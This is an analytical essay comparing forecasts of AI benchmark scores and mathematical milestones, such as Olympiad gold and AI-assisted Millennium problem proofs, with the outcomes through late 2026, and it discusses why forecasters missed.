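In August 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted the best score on four benchmarks on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. One was MMLU. Another was MATH, a set of contest problems on which the best model scored 6.9% at the time. Their forecasts for June 2022 were:

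| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10 points too low |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2 points too low |
| CIFAR-10 (with images altered to mislead the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% | 4 points too high |

The MATH and MMLU results were both above the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly fast.

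The miss on MATH was partly due to timing. Google published the 50.3% result, from its Minerva model, on the last day that counted for the forecast. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But timing doesn't explain why forecasters also expected slow progress over several years. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best score would exceed Minerva's.

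In July 2022, Steinhardt registered forecasts of benchmark scores for June 2023, under rules he set out in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared them with forecasts from Hypermind and from Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, so he was slightly too optimistic. The best MMLU score was 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. Metaculus did slightly better than Steinhardt.

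In July 2022, Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, almost 14 points below the eventual result. Steinhardt said at the time that it looked too low. He estimated that a laboratory could reach 74.2% just by combining the advantages of two existing models, Chinchilla and Minerva, which was more than the forecasters expected after another year of work.

Steinhardt based his MATH forecast partly on a list of possible improvements and an estimate of how much each would add. He could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points, and by his count the record rose by 18. He attributes about 11 of those points to GPT-4 being larger and better trained than Minerva and about 8 to training it on step-by-step solutions, minus about one because GPT-4 had less mathematical training text. He underestimated the benefit of scaling because he forgot that larger models usually get more data too.

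The question's rules also affected how accurate Steinhardt's forecast looked. The team that scored 69.6% had a better method for choosing among several answers, which added about 10 points, but it didn't count because they had trained it on data the rules excluded. With slightly looser rules, the result would have been close to 80%, and Steinhardt would have been too pessimistic about both benchmarks.

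### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

This tournament brought together 169 people in 2022. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. They forecast, among much else, the best scores on three language benchmarks in 2024. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities they gave to the results that occurred:

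| Benchmark | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The superforecasters and the specialists both underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters were 95% confident that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. Minerva reached 50% around the time they submitted those forecasts. According to Steinhardt, the specialists may have done better simply because they heard about Minerva before the deadline.

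A forecaster who underestimates progress on one of the three benchmarks will probably underestimate it on the others, because the same models tend to set records on all three. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities as if the results were independent gives about a one in 740 chance of all three, against one in 43 for the specialists. If the three results were instead certain to occur together or not at all, the superforecasters' chance could have been as high as 7%, which would still be a bad miss but a much less damning one.

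When the Forecasting Research Institute did its analysis, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Over all 38, individual participants did no better than two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat the extended trend.

This is a useful warning, although it has little bearing on benchmarks in particular. Many of the 38 questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, and a forecast of "no change" is hard to beat on such questions. The same forecast would have been badly wrong for MATH. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate over the whole set, so the specialists' advantage on AI did not carry over to the other questions.

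### Five benchmarks in 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people for the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. About three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. As Epoch AI reports in its analysis, their median forecasts were good on the whole:

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Result minus forecast | Difference in log-odds |
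|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | Not a percentage |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points | −0.55 |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points | +1.03 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points | +0.03 |

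On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the forecasts missed by about 10 percentage points on average. A forecaster who expected no change from the starting scores would have missed by an average of 30 points. The forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified and too pessimistic about OSWorld. These two errors were about the same size in log-odds, but the OSWorld error was nearly twice as large in percentage points.

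Epoch AI read a few dozen forecasters' explanations and found two likely reasons for the miss on Cybench. Some forecasters had argued that the tasks were hard, without extending the trend in the scores. Others had wrongly expected laboratories to withhold high scores on a security benchmark, because a model that did well might attract scrutiny as a possible hacking tool.

Models can do many OSWorld tasks without looking at the screen, but the forecasters who expected little progress thought the benchmark required understanding images of a screen, a weakness of language models. The outcome is also not fully reliable, because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025 and a tenth of the tasks use live data from the web. After Epoch AI wrote its analysis, the recorded result rose from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error.

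Old starting scores probably contributed to both misses. The survey's starting scores for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath included the results OpenAI had just announced for o3, while those for Cybench and OSWorld came from older models. During 2025, the best scores on Cybench and OSWorld each rose by about 2.1 in log-odds, compared with 0.5 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.8 on FrontierMath. Some of the apparent progress on Cybench and OSWorld may therefore reflect abilities that models like o3 already had but that the starting scores didn't capture.

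On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters gave sensible reasons for expecting a higher score. Reasoning models suit programming problems, laboratories work hard on this benchmark, and scores often climb quickly through the middle of the range. But the forecast of 88% left almost no room for failure. All the models Epoch AI had run had together solved only 87% of the problems, and it estimated that between 5% and 10% of the problems were faulty. If only 90% of the problems were solvable, a score of 88% meant solving about 98% of those. Epoch AI doubts that faulty problems held the record down to 81%, and suggests that chance may have played a part.

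The overall forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The median forecast made before o3 was announced was about 30% too low. That single announcement raised the record from 2% to about 25%, and the median forecast made afterwards was about 10% too high. The analyst who wrote Epoch AI's review also aimed too high. In May 2025, he expected the score to clearly pass 50% by the end of the year and thought even 75% was reasonable.

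Forecasters could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Over all five benchmarks, the ranges contained the result 81% of the time, varying from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. People who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so a good score in this survey is little evidence for either view.

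### FrontierMath from 2% to 94%

The record score on FrontierMath then rose much faster, from 40.7% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

Few of the people surveyed in 2025 expected this. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert predicted a score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of at least 90%, the level the institute counted as saturation.

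These figures refer to Tiers 1–3, the benchmark's main set of problems. Tier 4 is harder. In May 2026, traders in the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* put the chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of the year at 4%.

| Forecast | Target date | Tiers | Median | Best score by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, 2025 | 2030 | 1–3 | 75% | 94% |
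| Members of the public, 2025 | 2030 | 1–3 | 50% | 94% |
| Todd, 2025 | End of 2026 | 1–3 | 32% | 94% |
| Todd, 2025 | 2030 | 1–3 | 97% | 94% |
| Manifold, May 2026 | End of 2026 | 4 | 60–70% | 97.6% |

OpenAI reported the 97.6% score for GPT-6 Astra. On September 22, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reported that Astra had also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved.

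Benjamin Todd, a panel member who writes about AI, was more optimistic than most of the panel. He forecast 32% for the end of 2026, but the record had passed that by the end of 2025. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but the record reached 53% a year before that date.

Part of the rise in FrontierMath scores came from repairs to the benchmark in June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 as corrected and 5 as removed. If one in six of those 128 problems had a wrong answer on file, a model that solved everything correctly would have scored only about 93% before the revision. The share of faulty problems was almost as high in Tier 4, where 12 of 50 were corrected and 7 removed. The Manifold traders therefore had to predict in May both how much the models would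 improve and how much a repair would raise the scores.

The jump from 40.7% to 94% therefore overstates the improvement in the models, but the forecasts were still wrong even allowing for the repairs. Even if the best model of 2025 had missed all 128 faulty problems and would have solved every one once corrected, its score would have been about 83%, well short of 94%.

### Time horizons and AI 2027

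In spring 2026, forecasters also predicted the longest METR time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from the expert panel, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

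The experts' median forecast matches an extension of the old trend, though the panelists may have reasoned in some other way. Doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours in April gives about 3.4 hours by the end of December. METR had already revised that growth rate, and its January estimate of a 131-day doubling time for models since 2023 would have given about 5.8 hours. Todd had predicted six hours, and by October he thought that forecast was on track.

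Cotra used the newer data more fully. On January 14, 2026, the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she set her median at 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Her 20th-to-80th percentile range was 15 to 40 hours. A few weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Her mid-year review, *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), repeats that the forecast had soon seemed too low.

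Her January forecast now looks better than she thought. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is slightly above her January median, well inside her range, and far below 100 hours. The comparison is imperfect, because METR had moved to harder tasks by then and the figure covers only public models. But the 12-hour estimate that changed her mind was so uncertain that it was weak evidence of how far the trend had moved. She also had other reasons for changing her mind, including agents that had built large programs such as a C compiler.

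AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, instead overestimated the speed of progress. It describes AI taking over its own development and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as it had described. Using data up to July 2026, they raised this estimate to about 75%.

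Both figures depend on how one combines very different predictions, including some about revenue and computing power. Averaging within categories first gave the 65%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75% from the same 2025 data. The scenario described the course of events its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median, so slower progress did not necessarily contradict their overall forecast.

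The scenario's clearest benchmark miss was on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the record would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, so models made less than a fifth of the predicted gain. For time horizons, the forecast's accuracy depends on which curve is used. Progress was only 0.66 times as fast as the originally published graph implied, but that graph contained an error. Measured against a corrected curve from the same model, progress was 1.04 times as fast as predicted.

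### Trend windows, floors and ceilings

Todd blames his low forecasts mainly on two mistakes. In early 2025, he could not tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often picked a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought too much in percentage points. He now argues that near the bottom of the scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. The two steps are similar in log-odds, at about 0.7 and 0.8.

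FrontierMath shows how much these choices matter. Suppose that at the end of 2025 someone had extended the record in a straight line to September 2026:

| Scale | Trend since December 2024, after o3 | Trend since November 2024, before o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 53% | 67% |
| Log-odds | 55% | 89% |

The actual score was 94%. Using log-odds alone helped little, because the record had risen slowly during 2025. Starting the trend one month earlier, to include o3's jump, made a much larger difference. But the right window is easy to choose in hindsight, and the forecasters who gave o3's jump the most weight in early 2025 were too optimistic about that year. A forecaster with no good reason to prefer one window could calculate a forecast from each and report a range that covers at least both results.

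Log-odds are also misleading if the highest achievable score is below 100%. The record on SWE-bench Verified rose by a seemingly slow 0.5 in log-odds during 2025. If only 90% of the problems were solvable, the rise was 0.8, because each further success was a larger share of the solvable problems that remained. Forecasts for this benchmark would have been even more optimistic if forecasters had extended a fast log-odds trend. The number of problems that at least one model has solved gives a rough idea of where scores will begin to level off, although new models and repairs to the benchmark can raise that limit.

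Forecasts have been especially unreliable when the best score was still near the bottom of the scale. In 2021, when the best MATH score was 6.9%, Hypermind's forecast for the next year was 38 points too low. A year later, when the record was 50%, Hypermind forecast a range that included the actual score. A low score leaves more room for a large rise. It also gives forecasters less to extrapolate from, because a single new method can account for most of the record's history.

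How far ahead a forecast looked explains less about its accuracy than one might expect. Most of the good forecasts for 2025 looked about a year ahead, but so did the worst forecast for MATH, and actual time horizons had nearly passed the expert panel's forecast before the survey closed. On a benchmark with a ceiling, scores can even be easier to forecast for more distant dates. Todd's forecast of 97% for 2030 is still plausible, while his forecast of 32% for 2026, made at about the same time, was 62 points too low. He correctly expected models to master the benchmark, but more than three years too late. A forecast of when scores would pass 90% would have revealed that error much better than a forecast of the score in 2030.

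### How much these results can tell us

These forecasts together cover only about 20 benchmark results, many of which depend on the same few models. Both of the 2023 results that Steinhardt used to compare forecasters depended on GPT-4, and OpenAI's o3 changed the starting point for two of the five questions in the AI Digest survey. If the forecast errors had a correlation of 0.3 (an illustrative figure), the design-effect formula implies that 20 results would provide about as much information as three independent ones.

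Forecast errors were probably less correlated in 2025, when forecasters were too high on one benchmark, too low on two and nearly right on two. In 2026, the errors on FrontierMath and on the panel's time horizon forecast were all in the same direction. A survey that did well one year can therefore do badly on nearly every question the next if progress speeds up everywhere at once.

Steinhardt, Todd, Cotra and the team behind AI 2027 also graded their own forecasts. They all published their forecasts or reasoning in enough detail for others to check, but they chose which forecasts to review and when. The timing of a review can change the result. Cotra's January forecast, for example, looked poor in March and good in November.

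Forecasters will soon need new questions, because FrontierMath scores have little room left to rise. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still unsolved in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. The score starts from zero, so forecasters again have no trend to extend.

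## Case studies of milestones: Olympiad gold and open mathematical problems

Winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solving a famous open problem are both all-or-nothing milestones, and AI systems reached both earlier than most forecasters expected. Forecasters had more data on the Olympiad, where every entrant gets a score out of 42, than on open problems, which have no score until somebody solves them.

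### Olympiad gold

The Olympiad sets six problems over two days, each worth seven points. In the 2022 tournament that also asked about MATH and MMLU, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold by 2025 and domain experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025:

| Year | Best AI score | Gold cutoff | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
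| 2024 | 28 | 29 | Silver |
| 2025 | 35 | 35 | Gold |
| 2026 | 42 | Below 42 | Gold, with full marks |

The 2024 score came from two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which divided the problems between them. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 the next year. In July 2026, AFP reported full marks for systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks, according to NDTV.

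The best score rose by seven points a year, the value of one problem, while the medal changed only once. The organizers set the gold cutoff after marking so that roughly one contestant in twelve wins gold. The cutoff therefore varies with the difficulty of the problems and the strength of the contestants, and it rose from 24 points in 2021 to 34 in 2022. Google DeepMind's 28 points in 2024 would have earned gold under the 2021 cutoff. If graders had deducted one more point from both Google DeepMind and OpenAI in 2025, neither would have reached gold. Olympiad officials marked Google DeepMind's proofs, while three former medalists marked OpenAI's. Someone who had forecast all three scores to within a point could still have been wrong by a year about the date of the gold medal.

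A simple model shows how much the cutoff matters. Suppose an AI system has the same chance of solving each of the six problems, independently, and gets full marks for each one it solves. A cutoff of 24 then requires four solutions, while a cutoff of 29 or 35 requires five:

| Chance of solving each problem | Expected score | Chance of gold with a cutoff of 24 | Chance of gold with a cutoff of 29 or 35 |
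|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 17 | 18% | 4% |
| 60% | 25 | 54% | 23% |
| 80% | 34 | 90% | 66% |
| 90% | 38 | 98% | 89% |

At 60%, an easier cutoff more than doubles the chance of gold without any change in the system.

In 2022, forecasters had no series of Olympiad scores to extend. After July 2024 they had one score, a point below gold, and gold within a year or two was a reasonable guess. Results from public models supported that guess much less. When MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests, gave them the 2025 problems, the best scored 13 points, six short of a bronze medal and 22 short of the score OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved with unreleased models.

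The exact wording of a question mattered too. In July 2025, forecasters on Metaculus (2023) expected a publicly available language model to reach gold in January 2026 and an open-source one in June 2026. They gave a 17% chance that anyone would win the main XTX prize for an AI gold medal in 2025. The results that July came from private models, so they settled none of these questions.

The method also changed while the points rose steadily. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025, both laboratories used general reasoning models that read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the four and a half hours that contestants get each day. A forecaster who extrapolated from the progress of formal proof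 systems could have predicted the date about right, even though the winning systems did not use that technology.

Combinatorics remained a weakness in 2025. AlphaProof solved neither combinatorics problem in 2024, and the only problem that both laboratories missed in 2025 was also combinatorics. The total score doesn't show this, but it matters for a forecast because an exam with two hard combinatorics problems could have kept both laboratories below gold.

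### What forecasters expected for open problems

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By the start of 2026, only the Poincaré conjecture had been solved, by the Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman.

Todd describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this rank was about 2054. In the summer of 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked their expert panel about AI solving a Millennium problem "or substantially assisting" in solving one. The median expert gave this a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040, so the panel's forecast reaches 50% in the late 2030s. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%.

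The panel's question was easier because AI assistance counted, but harder because the Clay Institute had to accept the solution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that Clay requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. He gave only a 2% chance for 2027, since a proof would have had to appear by the end of 2025. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, mainly because the head of Google DeepMind had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem.

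Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was stricter. It required an AI system to solve the problem "operating independently" and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In June 2026, the median of its 17 forecasters was December 2035, only seven months earlier than the July 2025 median. In November 2025, forecasters on a related question by isinlor (2020) put the chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem at 38%.

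### From the first well-known problem to the Riemann hypothesis

On May 20, 2026, an OpenAI model resolved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) calls it the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model. In August, OpenAI's Astra solved ten more open problems. On September 8, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can break down. On October 6, it released results on 372 open problems at once.

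On November 20, exactly six months after the unit distance result, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This Millennium problem dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a particular function. The locations of those zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, and by the next day independent mathematicians had verified every step with several proof-checking programs.

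AI had thus solved two Millennium problems 28 years before the survey's median date. It is less clear whether the panel's forecast for 2030 was wrong. If a journal publishes one of the proofs in 2027, Clay could accept it in 2029. But Clay took seven years to recognize Perelman's proof, and a similar delay would push acceptance to about 2034. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not intend to seek the Navier–Stokes prize. Mayland's 2% forecast for 2027 will almost certainly earn an excellent score, although AI solved a Millennium problem more than a year before that deadline.

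AI's share of the credit could also be disputed. The panel's rules require five specialists to agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible to produce without AI. Williams reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement. If that draft is correct, the specialists might decide that the result did not need AI. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the Navier–Stokes paper as the joint output of mathematicians and AI models, which may not meet Metaculus's requirement for independence.

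### Did test scores give warning?

Scores on FrontierMath, which had almost saturated by September 2026, indicated the direction of progress well but gave little indication of when milestones would occur. Forecasters disagreed about whether success on problems with known answers would carry over to unsolved ones. Todd expected a larger gap between performance on the two and gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. Mayland said he did not know whether the benchmarks were a useful guide, because Millennium problems demand deep thought over very long periods.

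Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduced a benchmark of unsolved problems around the start of 2026, was more optimistic, describing AI as likely to soon solve problems that no human had solved. The forecast came true within months, but it covered unsolved problems in general, many of which are unsolved because few people have tried them.

The gap that Todd expected did exist for a while. In August 2026, a contributor to Understanding AI noted that AI had solved only 3 of the 50 problems on Epoch AI's new benchmark, mostly less interesting ones. By then the best models were scoring near the top of the ordinary FrontierMath test. Three months later, the Riemann hypothesis had been solved. A forecaster could reasonably have inferred from FrontierMath that open problems would come next, but not whether they would take three months or ten years.

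More than half of the rise in the record FrontierMath score came in 2026. Much of the evidence that might have changed a forecaster's mind therefore arrived in the same few months as the first solutions to open problems.

### Money, rivals and a choice of problem

OpenAI's attempt at Navier–Stokes depended on decisions that no score could have revealed. According to the August comment on Understanding AI, OpenAI had already tried Millennium problems without success. In September, about 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, equivalent to one agent working for a century. Daily Baltic gives an estimated cost of at least $10 million. The tokens for all ten of Astra's August results would have cost roughly $2,000, according to an OpenAI statement that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The two figures measure cost differently,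 but OpenAI clearly spent thousands of times more on Navier–Stokes.

OpenAI did so after hearing that other mathematicians were working on similar research, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. Without those rivals, OpenAI might have spent the money on another problem or waited for a model that could do the work more cheaply.

The Riemann proof also depended on Alpöge's choices, and a forecast of Claude's ability could not have included his decision to attempt it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he had been interested in the problem since his student days. He steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

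### Looking for a smooth measure of a proof

A proof is either right or wrong, so solving an open problem is an all-or-nothing metric. If the sudden jump from unsolved to solved is an artifact of that metric, a smoother measure should have shown gradual progress before the proof.

Mathematicians had measures of progress on the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the zeta function's zeros in a certain strip lie on the strip's center line. In 1974, Norman Levinson proved that at least a third of them do, and by 2020 other mathematicians had raised this to five twelfths. At that rate, reaching 100% would take more than another 300 years. Even that might not prove the hypothesis, because a vanishingly small share of the zeros could still lie elsewhere.

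The width of the region known to contain no zeros is more closely related to the full proof. Until October 2026, mathematicians could exclude only a sliver at the edges of the strip, which became narrower further up. One of OpenAI's October papers then excluded an eighth of the strip on each side. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that this proof has a Lean version and that somebody has replicated the check. Ignoring the sliver, the excluded share went from zero to 25% on October 6 and to everything except the center line on November 20. A forecaster tracking this share would have seen no progress for more than a century, and then a jump 45 days before the full proof.

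The AI systems themselves may still have improved gradually. Both measures record what mathematicians have proved, and a model may get much better at mathematics before it proves anything new. A forecaster could not have tracked the probability that models gave to the correct answer, because an unsolved problem has no known answer. Now that a proof exists, researchers could check how well older models predict its steps. If the probabilities rose gradually from model to model, that would give the artifact argument some support, although this check could not have helped anyone forecast the proof.

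A better smooth measure is the share of a fixed list of open problems that a model solves within a fixed budget. Epoch AI's benchmark could provide this measure. *About FrontierMath* explains that the benchmark also sorts the problems by mathematical significance, so a forecaster could see whether models were progressing from minor problems to major ones. Only 3 of the 50 problems had been solved as of August, which gave forecasters little data to extrapolate from, but more than the Riemann hypothesis alone.

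### Which problem, and how many

Forecasters had some success in guessing that Navier–Stokes might be solved early. Scientific American describes a natural route to it through simpler equations for fluids without friction, an approach that had already worked in 2022 for a related problem about compressible fluids such as air. Google DeepMind was publicly working on the problem with the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano. In December 2025, traders in the prediction market *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* gave that team a 22% chance, but a different laboratory solved the problem.

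Hardly anyone foresaw the Riemann proof. Williams reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that at least one more Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, or about 2% for each of the five left after Navier–Stokes if spread evenly. Even the partial result in October surprised specialists. Tim Santens writes in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had considered it "complete science fiction".

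The total number of problems solved should be easier to forecast than whether a model will solve a particular one. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and obtained 372 results, a rate of 9.3%. If successes were independent, a similar set of 4,000 problems should yield about the same number, with a standard deviation of about 18. A forecaster who assumed the wrong rate could miss by much more. The August commenter on Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried, which would imply 40 to 200 solutions. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, which would imply 1,800, though the problems behind that figure were presumably easier or more carefully chosen.

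The total also depends on what counts as a solution. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 156 had a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. A forecast of 200 solutions would therefore have been too low if it counted every problem described as fully solved, but too high if it counted only those with a complete Lean proof.

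Counting from a pre-existing list removes some of this freedom. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) suggests using collections such as the Millennium problems, though it calls the resulting rate a crude metric. A fixed list can still mislead. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the website cataloging Erdős's problems changed 111 of them from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but some of the solutions were already years old, so part of the increase came from better searching for existing solutions.

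*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives the broadest count of resolved open problems, which it ranks by how often papers mention them. AI and mathematicians resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four. Extending the old trend would have given a forecast of none or perhaps one, so the total was forecast as badly as the individual problems.

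The shared cause is probably the models. Suppose a forecaster had known that each of the 100 problems had a 32% chance of being solved. If the outcomes were independent, the number solved would have a standard deviation of about five. With an illustrative correlation of 0.3 between outcomes, it would be about 26. One improvement in the models can make dozens of problems solvable at once, and one large release can make their solutions public in the same week.

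The new rate can't continue for long on a fixed list. At 32 every six months, the other 68 would last about 13 months, and they are probably harder on average. Tao (2026) argues that good problems are a resource that mathematicians are using up. Anyone can invent unlimited new problems, but mathematicians would learn nothing from most of them.

### A milestone that came late

On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, progress was slower than AI 2027 had forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the best score in mid-2025 was 10.5 points below the forecast of 85%. The record was still below 85% at the end of the year, so the milestone was at least six months late. At the pace of the second half of 2025, gaining those 10.5 points would take about ten months.

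This milestone had a clear definition and a long record of scores, which the Riemann hypothesis lacked. But it was close to the benchmark's ceiling, where scores rise slowly, so a small error in the forecast score produces a large error in the forecast date.

These three cases can't show how often milestone forecasts fail, or whether they usually err in one direction. Olympiad gold and the Riemann hypothesis are well known partly because they surprised people. Suppose perfectly calibrated forecasters give each of 200 milestones a 5% chance. About ten will happen, and since few people write about the other 190, a history covering only those ten would make the forecasters look badly wrong.

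The Olympiad forecast is somewhat better evidence than the others because the tournament's organizers chose the question in 2022, before anyone knew the answer. Across that question and the three on language benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts gave them 24.6%. So the Olympiad was not an isolated miss, but four results that all depend on progress in language models are a small sample. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030.
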